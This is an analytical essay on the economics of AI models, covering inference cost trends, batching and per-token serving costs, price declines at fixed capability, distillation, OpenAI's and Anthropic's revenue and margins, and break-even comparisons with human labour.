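Replying to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that reinforcement learning often works by making longer outputs useful, and that users pay for those outputs each time. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million.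 Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of fivefold a year.

The cost falls because developers distill models into smaller ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips with better software. In Denain's example, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later at the fastest rate of decline. He acknowledges that the trend could slow, since very small models may never become good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate how capable distilled models are.

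Denain also doubts the figure of 10,000 because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers, and because better training methods could change the slope. Pretraining loss fell during 2026, which is another reason to doubt Ord's conclusion that longer reasoning was the main option left.

Denain's and Ord's claims about cost are largely compatible because they apply to different customers. Denain is right about a customer who needs the same contract checked every year, since that job keeps getting cheaper. Ord is right about a laboratory or trading firm that always wants the best available result. It pays the launch price each time, and by the time last year's capability has become cheap, the firm or laboratory is already buying a newer, more expensive one.

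### How far money can lift a fixed model

Paying for more inference is therefore partly a way to get a capability early. If a buyer spends 25 times the normal amount on a problem, and the cost of that result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, others will be able to get it at the normal price in about 1.4 to 2 years. That lead could be valuable to a company racing for a patent or a government looking for flaws in its own software.

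Spending more compute at the moment of use helps only with results within the model's reach. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of small open-weight models, 10,000 tries at each problem in a set of programming contests, and the models solved none. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as token use grew in every release period studied, although newer models could usually use more tokens before they stopped improving. Stronger models can also gain more from each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, and it gained about five times as much from each additional inference token on a test of scientific coding.

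How much extra compute raises the success rate also depends on how many problems the buyer has. Suppose each try costs $1 and has a 2% chance of success, and answers are cheap to check. A buyer with $1 million and one problem will almost certainly solve it with most of the money unspent. A buyer who spends the same $1 million on one try at each of a million problems will solve about 20,000 of them. Solving 87% of them would take up to 100 tries per problem, which requires up to $100 million and enough chips to run 100 million tries.

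## What does it cost to rent capability without owning compute?

A customer who sends OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an 8,000-token contract and gets back 1,000 tokens of comments pays about 7 cents. The investor Tunguz lists the model's price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so the contract costs 4 cents and the comments cost 3. The customer needs no chips, owes nothing in a month without requests, and pays nothing in advance toward the billions of dollars that developers of such models spend on research. However, the customer never receives the model's weights (its trained parameters).

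A company that checks 1,000 contracts a day would pay far more to rent chips than to buy tokens from a model's developer. The work needs a million tokens of output a day, which Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, sells for $4, plus a charge for input. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the GB200 at $6.22 an hour, so a rack of 72 costs $448 an hour, or about $10,750 a day. According to Epoch AI, such a rack can generate about 400,000 tokens a second when it runs Kimi K2.6 on short requests, so it would produce the company's daily output in two and a half seconds.

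### How customers share a rack

Tokens are cheap because hundreds of customers use the same chips at the same moment, which engineers call batching, and each reading of the model's parameters from memory serves them all. In Epoch's model, a rack that reads 8,000 tokens from each of *B* customers and writes 1,000 tokens for each needs

$$t = \max(869 + 0.5B,\; 1.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Reading the parameters once per token takes most of the 869 milliseconds, however many customers there are. Each customer adds half a millisecond of reading stored data about their text and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can move data and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time.

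| Customers in the batch | Time for the batch | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | $108 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | $1.14 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | $0.19 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | $0.19 |

Each new customer lowers the cost per token for everyone, up to 869 customers. Beyond that, the rack is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, and extra customers only lengthen the wait. The $108 figure overstates what a real lone user would pay, because that user could rent fewer chips and would need only some of Kimi's parameters for each token. Still, a company with few requests can't fill a batch by itself, so it does better to buy from a seller who can.

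### What a token costs to produce

The speeds in the table are theoretical. Real racks lose time to communication between chips and to imperfect software, so Epoch's final estimate is 400,000 tokens a second. Epoch gives a per-rack figure only for short requests. The other two rows below are that figure scaled in proportion to Epoch's estimates for all the Blackwell racks Nvidia had sold.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
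|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400,000 | $0.31 |
| 25,000 | 120,000 | $1.04 |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | $12.44 |

These costs rise and fall with the rental price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200, a closely related chip, at $9.52 an hour in late November, which would make every figure about 50% higher. A hyperscaler that owns its chips pays roughly $2 an hour for them, which would cut the figures by two-thirds.

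Moonshot's $4 price is 13 times the cost of production on short requests. On the longest requests it covers only a third of the cost, but the customer also pays for 128 million tokens of input, and a charge of 7 cents per million would cover the rest. Agents are cheaper to serve than the figure in the last row, because they send back mostly the same text at each step and the seller can reuse its stored data about that text. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agentic requests now dominate sellers' traffic. In their benchmark of such work, chips could reuse stored data for over 95% of the input.

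GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi, partly because it is probably a larger model. Epoch guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin on its models, meaning that half the price is left after the cost of serving, and that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. But the rack's figures suggest that Kimi costs less to serve than its price of $4 per million output tokens. For the cost to reach $4, a rack would have to run at 8% of its capacity on short requests, or 26% on requests with 25,000 tokens of input. Moonshot's costs may well be higher than the rack's figures suggest, since export controls make it hard for a Chinese company to get Blackwell racks.

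Idle time accounts for another part of the gap. A seller needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them are little used at night. If a rack is busy 40% of the time, the cost of short requests rises from 31 to 78 cents per million output tokens. Research adds to the gap too. In 2025 Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on research and inference compute, a total of $2.52 for each dollar spent on inference. With the same ratio, a seller of a Kimi-sized model would need revenue of $1.96 per million output tokens, including what it charged for input, to cover its compute. Anthropic's own revenue was less than $2.52 per dollar of inference, so its customers were not yet paying the full cost of the research.

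### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

API customers get more for their money each year, but researchers disagree about how much more. Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks over three years, the price of matching a given model's score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Epoch had compared only prices per token, which misses the longer answers of reasoning models and makes the fall look faster. Gundlach's team also used prices only from April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out the first years of the market, when prices may have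 fallen unusually quickly. Even in their data, the rate depends heavily on the score. On a science benchmark, prices fell 1.7-fold a year among the lowest-scoring models and 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold each year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a science test for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price falls by an average of 47% a quarter, with a drop of 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score and 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because the first seller can charge a premium until rivals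 catch up. The slowdown probably explains some of the disagreement between estimates, since a study that concentrates on recently reached scores will find a faster fall than one that follows older scores.

All three estimates follow the cheapest models that reach a score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 list prices from across the market and found that the price per token at constant capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) between January 2025 and July 2026. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. So a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets something like the 13-fold decline, while one who stays with the same model gets almost none of it.

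Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini arrived, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The estimated fall also depends on the benchmarks used to measure capability. Zhu found signs that test questions from six of them had leaked into training data. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it roughly halved the estimated fall under two of the three statistical treatments. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, although the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman's work identifies as the cheapest for their capability.

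Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. On the science benchmark, prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Anyone can host these models, so there is little room for profit in their prices. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of 1.4, and better algorithms explain the remaining 3.2. Prices for all models together fell 5.3-fold a year, so competition seems to have added only about 15%. On competition mathematics, prices fell 11.7-fold a year for all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight models, which suggests that competition reduced profits much more there, though the ranges overlap. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual decline, a job that costs $1 million today would cost $244 in six years.

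Sellers can also cut prices by accepting losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggested that the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses. Unlike price cuts that come from better algorithms, those funded by investors may not last once the funding stops.

### Why the best models stay expensive

New models tend to launch at about the price of the models they beat. The average list price in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year, even as each unit of capability got cheaper. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's price, but GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.4, which had come out six weeks earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and left its flagship's price unchanged. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the price ratio between OpenAI's most and least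 expensive models rose from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1 in a single announcement.

The strongest models also write more tokens. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best available result costs ten times more. Gundlach's team found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On the science benchmark, scores improved about half as fast when the team held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

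Many businesses have responded by shifting some of their use from frontier models to cheaper ones. According to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026), the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. If frontier tokens cost ten times as much as others, that shift alone would lower the average price by about 12%. Public price indexes kept falling into October, which *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) treats as a possible sign of weaker demand. Customers may instead have found cheap models good enough for routine work, which would lower the average price even if their demand for AI was still growing.

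### Paying by the task

A customer who wants finished work can compare prices per task. Artificial Analysis found that Google's new model scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Anthropic's customers could roughly halve their bills for this kind of work by switching, unless they need something the test doesn't measure.

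Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Suppose Opus costs $5 a task and Ergo 50 cents. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves $450 but fails 20 more times, so it is the better buy if fixing each extra failure costs less than $22.50.

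A customer with a reliable automatic test can give every task to Ergo and pass only the failures to Opus, at an average cost of $0.50 + 0.35 × $5 = $2.25 per task. This is less than half the price of using Opus for everything, and it solves at least as many tasks. Without such a test, somebody has to read all of Ergo's work to find the failures, which could easily cost more than the $2.75 saved per task.

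Customers can also adapt an open-weight model to their own work. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* reports a trial by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Further training raised Kimi K2.6's success rate on 100 legal tasks from 11% to 15%, while Claude Opus succeeded on 14%. The 100 tasks cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus, or $5.60 and $68 per success. Kimi's one-task lead is negligible, but Opus cost about eleven times as much. Both models failed most of the tasks. Cursor, which makes coding tools, trained Kimi K2.5 into a model that it now sells as part of its own product.

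A company with enough work can save money by running an open-weight model on rented chips. A full rack rents for $448 an hour, the price of 112 million output tokens from Moonshot, or about 112,000 short requests. Renting the rack costs less for a company with more requests than that each hour, and the threshold is lower once Moonshot's charge for input is included. Few companies have that many requests at every hour of the day. The others can pay to use open-weight models through hosts that batch many customers' requests together, and they can change hosts without changing models.

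### What the seller can refuse

An API customer can use a model only while the seller allows it. The seller can limit how many requests each customer makes, as Anthropic did when it cut quotas at peak hours. It can also raise the price, retire the model or close the customer's account. A company that has built its product around one model may then have to rewrite and retest the product for another. In their price records, Gundlach and colleagues found that some old models had become more expensive, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can at least move them to other chips.

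Sellers also restrict what customers may do with a model's outputs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms limit using them to build competing models, though customers can use them in almost any other business.

Some capability isn't for sale to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations were to use it to secure their software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, but its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Developers also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the best capability available to rent is usually somewhat behind the best that exists.

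Such restrictions are temporary if other developers can catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That delay may matter little to a company that wants to check its own code, unless an attacker has the stronger model in the meantime.

### Turning rented answers into a model

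Distillation lets a customer keep part of the capability they rent. They write a large set of prompts, pay a strong model (the teacher) to answer them, and discard the answers that fail a check. They then train a weaker model (the student) to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining. The customer owns the student's weights, which keep working even after the teacher's seller closes the account.

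Almost all the money goes to the teacher's answers. At GPT-5.5's price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $30,000, plus the charge for input. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on those billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $700 at $2.50 a chip-hour. With a hundred times as many answers, the customer would spend $3 million on the teacher and $70,000 on training. Even $3 million is tiny compared with the billions that developers spend on research.

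The low cost is partly misleading because it leaves out the cost of pretraining the student, which has to be a capable model already. The student mainly learns the skills that the prompts require. A seller can make copying harder by hiding its model's intermediate reasoning, so that the student trains only on the conclusions. The customer also needs computers to run the student, and will have to buy new answers when a better teacher comes out.

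Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and isn't inherently illegal, though it can break a seller's terms. During talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

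The share of China's progress that comes from distillation is uncertain. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million on research compute in less than a year, which gives some support to the second view, since companies that could simply copy a teacher model would have little reason to spend that much. But distillation would still save them a lot of trial and error. If American sellers blocked it, Chinese developers would keep the models they had already trained but would have to pay for more of their own experiments to improve them.

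## How does capability turn back into revenue?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate revenue of $2.1 billion. By August 2026 it was $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Few companies of their size, if any, have grown as fast.

| Run-rate revenue, in billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
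| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Start of 2026 | about 20 | 9 | 30 |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of October 2026 | about 50 | 81 | about 131 |

The last row combines figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, both from EconoTimes. Anthropic's own figure appears in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) names no source for the OpenAI figure.

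Combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew at an annualized rate of 7.5-fold between January and August 2026. Over the next three months, the rate dropped to about 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

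Run rates overstate the annual income of a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two, according to a Reuters column quoted by Willison (2026). That gave $81 billion at the end of October, but the company took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September. OpenAI's full-year revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

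### Two ways to count the same sale

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. If serving the customer costs $40, each developer makes $40, but Anthropic's margin is 40% and OpenAI's is 50%.

OpenAI's reported annual revenue differed by about $20 billion depending on the method used to calculate it. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that investors had wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's, and that OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion.

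Early in 2026, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. By the published figures it did, with $65 billion against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. But if OpenAI's August revenue is scaled up in the same proportion as its September revenue, it comes to about $56 billion, which makes Anthropic's lead much smaller. By the end of September the two companies were roughly level.

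### Who pays, and for what

Anthropic earns most of its money from usage charges. These brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion (Sacra's *Anthropic*). An individual subscription costs between $20 and $200 a month, which limits what Anthropic can earn from a subscriber who never buys extra usage. Usage charges have no such limit, so a company can spend far more without adding a user. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may call the model many times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. Enterprise contracts often combine the two, with a fee for each employee and API rates for whatever the employee uses.

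A small share of customers provides most of Anthropic's revenue. About 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each over the year to September, an average of $2.2 million. Some 40 million smaller customers paid an average of about $230, close to the yearly price of the cheapest individual plan. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in that period came from customers who broke its rules, so enforcing those rules fully could cost it roughly $2 billion.

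OpenAI has a much larger consumer business than Anthropic. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them without paying, and OpenAI has begun testing advertising on its free and low-priced plans. If advertisers paid an average of $10 a year per user (an invented figure), that would add $10 billion, or a fifth of OpenAI's run rate. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude. OpenAI has also been catching up in Anthropic's main market, and its enterprise sales more than doubled between July and late September 2026.

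Companies can earn money from AI capability without selling it. If a company with $200 billion a year in advertising revenue uses a better model to choose which ads each person sees, and earns 2% more as a result, it gains $4 billion a year, which it reports as advertising revenue. Google can also put its Gemini models into its search engine and office software, where customers may pay nothing extra for them. Totals for "AI revenue" leave out most of these gains, so they understate the return on compute for companies that already have a large business to improve.

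### How closely revenue follows capability

The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace held throughout, the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 12% per point in 2025, 15% per point between January and August 2026, and 6% per point in the three months after that. The link between scores and revenue growth is loose, since scores rose fairly steadily while revenue growth sped up and then slowed.

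If training methods stay the same, each additional point takes about 17% more training compute. Revenue grew by less than 17% per point even in its best months, and some of that growth would have happened without better models. This rough comparison suggests that a developer relying only on more training compute would see its training costs rise faster than its sales. Better algorithms and cheaper chips have so far prevented this.

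Revenue can also jump when capability passes a threshold. Suppose 1,000 companies are considering a coding agent. If the agent completes half of its tasks, 50 companies think it is worth buying despite the trouble of checking its work. At 70%, 600 do, and at 90%, 700 do. The first 20-percentage-point improvement multiplies the number of buyers by twelve, while the second increases it by only a sixth.

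Something like the first jump seems to have happened after November 2025. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while the usual trend in the index would have added only three or four points. OpenAI's revenue made a similar jump with ChatGPT. The company earned about $28 million in 2022, when its models were a niche product for developers, and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

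### Progress and diffusion

Revenue can grow because models improve (progress) or because more people start using what existing models can already do (diffusion). The distinction matters for forecasts because diffusion slows once most potential customers have bought.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026 (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This means that for every $100 a group of customers had paid a year earlier, the same group now paid about $900, even counting those who had left. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, about three-quarters of the latest revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

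This shows that Anthropic didn't grow mainly by signing up new companies, but not how much of the growth came from better models. An existing customer might have given Claude to ten times as many engineers, which is diffusion inside one company. It might equally have given the same engineers an agent that could handle bigger jobs, which is progress. Progress also helps diffusion, because a better model gives slow adopters a new reason to start. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving.

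Revenue depends on how a model compares with its rivals as well as on its absolute quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects Anthropic's slower sales growth in the third quarter with users' reactions to new models: they disliked three successive versions of Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Claude models were still more capable than they had been in the spring, when sales were growing three times as fast. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, so the models may not fully explain the slowdown.

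### The short working life of a model

A developer has to recover a model's research cost before something better replaces the model. That money has to come from the model's gross profit, which is the revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and its successor, GPT-5.2, in December. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that OpenAI earned about $6 billion over those four months and spent roughly half of it on serving customers, leaving a gross profit of about $3 billion. Staff, marketing and other running costs probably used up all of that. Even without those costs, GPT-5 would have needed almost seven months at the same rate of sales to pay back the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before the launch.

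The result depends on how much of OpenAI's research cost Epoch assigns to GPT-5. Much of what OpenAI learned would also have gone into GPT-5.2 and later models, and counting a longer research period would have raised that cost. Prices for a new capability fall fastest at first, so three more months of sales may not earn profit at the original rate.

A company can lose money every year even if each of its models earns more than it cost to develop. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion in gross profit the next year, when the company is spending $5 billion on its successor. The accounts for that year show a loss of $3 billion. The same business would be profitable if the next model cost no more than the last, provided that rivals also stopped increasing their spending.

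### Margins in 2026

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 left a gross margin of 40% after inference compute alone, but it did not cover research compute as well. That changed in 2026, according to quarterly figures from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and from Sacra. (Some entries below follow from their totals by subtraction or division.)

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
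|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| First, 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

Each extra dollar of compute came with $3.15 of extra revenue from the first quarter to the second, but only $1.25 from the second to the third. Anthropic attributes the drop to the $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term compute. Some of the extra compute also went into research.

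Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its margin was 15%, down from 19%. This adjusted margin somewhat overstates profitability, because paying employees in shares dilutes the other owners' stakes.

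Competition was also starting to affect prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter, and would have grown by 52% without the cuts and discounts, assuming customers had used just as much.

### How much of the value the seller keeps

A buyer will pay extra for a better model only up to the value of the improvement. If *V* is what the work is worth to the buyer, the highest price a seller can charge is

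$$P_{\max} = P_{\text{rival}} + (V - V_{\text{rival}})$$

Suppose the best model's work on a task is worth $10 to a buyer, while an open-weight rival's work is worth $8 and costs 50 cents. The seller of the best model can charge at most $2.50, which leaves the buyer with the other $7.50. If the rival improves until its work is worth $9.50 at the same price, the most the seller can charge falls to $1, even though the best model is as good as before. A developer's revenue therefore depends heavily on how far its model is ahead of its rivals.

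Economists call the buyer's share consumer surplus. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), asked American users how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which implied a national benefit of about $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year was $3.7 billion. People may value a tool differently in a survey, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Sellers couldn't necessarily raise prices twenty-fold, because someone who would want $98 to give up every chatbot might switch from one to another to save $5.

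Business customers can switch too. Many companies use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new versions come out. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute commitments are fixed. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue.

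Open-weight models limit prices further. American hosts offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 on US servers and keep no customer data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models. But because the weights are free, their developers collect little of the value. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Chinese companies' income comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licences, and gains in their cloud and advertising businesses.

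This revenue gap is much larger than the Chinese companies' lag in capability would suggest, since they were only six to seven months behind in hacking. Seven months before August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning almost 30% of what they earned that August. A model brings in much less revenue once customers can buy a more capable one, although weaker hardware and a different home market surely also hold the Chinese companies back.

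### More thresholds, or a last spurt

The growth of 2026 could be one in a series of surges. Coding was the first kind of office work that agents did well enough to sell on a huge scale. Finance, law or scientific research might follow with their own surges when agents become reliable enough in those fields. Alternatively, coding may have been an unusually good fit, because software is easy to test and programmers like new tools, and growth may now slow as it has in other maturing industries.

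If the two companies' revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive, but it shows that within that time either growth must slow or AI must reshape the whole economy. They also expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually even if capability froze in August 2027, provided that scores had kept rising until then and combined revenue had passed $300 billion.

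The slowdown since August fits the view that the coding surge is maturing, and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. The slowdown is much weaker evidence about whether more thresholds lie ahead. Growth also slowed after ChatGPT's first year, before coding agents sped it up again, and early in 2026 both companies reportedly expected a slower year than the trend implied, shortly before Anthropic tripled its run rate in a single quarter. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. To match the third quarter's 47% growth, Anthropic would need revenue of about $25 billion, an average run rate of $100 billion. Its run rate was $81 billion a month into the quarter.

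## When is AI labour cheaper than human labour?

Developers can keep raising their revenue only if customers find more work that a model does more cheaply than a person. A customer pays for the model's tokens, including those used in failed attempts, and for somebody to find out which attempts failed. On token prices alone, the model can look much cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared the cost of an hour's debugging in 2025, which was $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5, provided that GPT-5 could do it.

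### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the cost of one attempt by the model, *c* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *h* what a person would charge for the same task. A customer who keeps trying until an attempt passes needs 1/*p* attempts on average and pays for a check each time. AI is therefore cheaper when

$$\frac{a+c}{p} < h$$

Retrying may be pointless if the model repeats its mistakes. The customer could instead try once and hand the task to a person if the model fails, at an average cost of *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*. This is less than *h* in exactly the cases where retrying costs less than *h*, so the rule covers both strategies.

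Suppose a person who costs $75 an hour needs two hours for a task, and one attempt by the model costs $10.

| Success rate | Time to check | Cost of one attempt and check | Average cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 minutes | $17.50 | $19 | $150 |
| 50% | 6 minutes | $17.50 | $35 | $150 |
| 90% | 1 hour | $85 | $94 | $150 |
| 50% | 1 hour | $85 | $170 | $150 |

In the last row, where checking takes an hour, 88% of the cost is the checker's pay. Even if the model were free, the total would fall only to $150, the same as hiring the person. From there, a customer would save more by cutting the check to six minutes than by finding a model that succeeds 90% of the time.

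The analyst firm Signal65 calculated that $100 buys 41 correctly completed office tasks from Claude Fable 5.1 ($2.44 each) and 1,295 from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model (8 cents each). At $75 an hour, $2.44 pays for about two minutes of a person's time, so having someone check a result for longer than that costs more than producing it with either model.

Customers can also skip the check and accept the mistakes. In the 90% case, they would pay $10 and run a 10% risk of a bad result. If a bad result does $500 of damage, the average cost is $60, which is less than the $94 with an hour's check. If it does $5,000 of damage, the average cost is $510, and checking is cheaper.

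### Tests on real work

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals set tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or an engineering design, and other experts compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. In the original paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4.

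Patwardhan's team also measured the quantities in the break-even rule. A task took a human expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361, while reviewing the finished work took 109 minutes and cost $86. One attempt by GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, under 1/400 of the expert's cost, but an attempt and its review together cost about $87, and only 39% of attempts succeeded. Each success therefore cost about $87 ÷ 0.39, or $223, which is 1.6 times cheaper than the expert. At the 83% success rate and the same costs, a success would cost $105. Even a model that never failed would cost $87 per task if somebody still had to review everything, so the review limits the saving to about fourfold.

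The Remote Labor Index tests models on harder commissions, including 3D design, architecture, video and audio. It has 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Claude Fable 5 set the new record, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder gives Fable's score as 16.1%.

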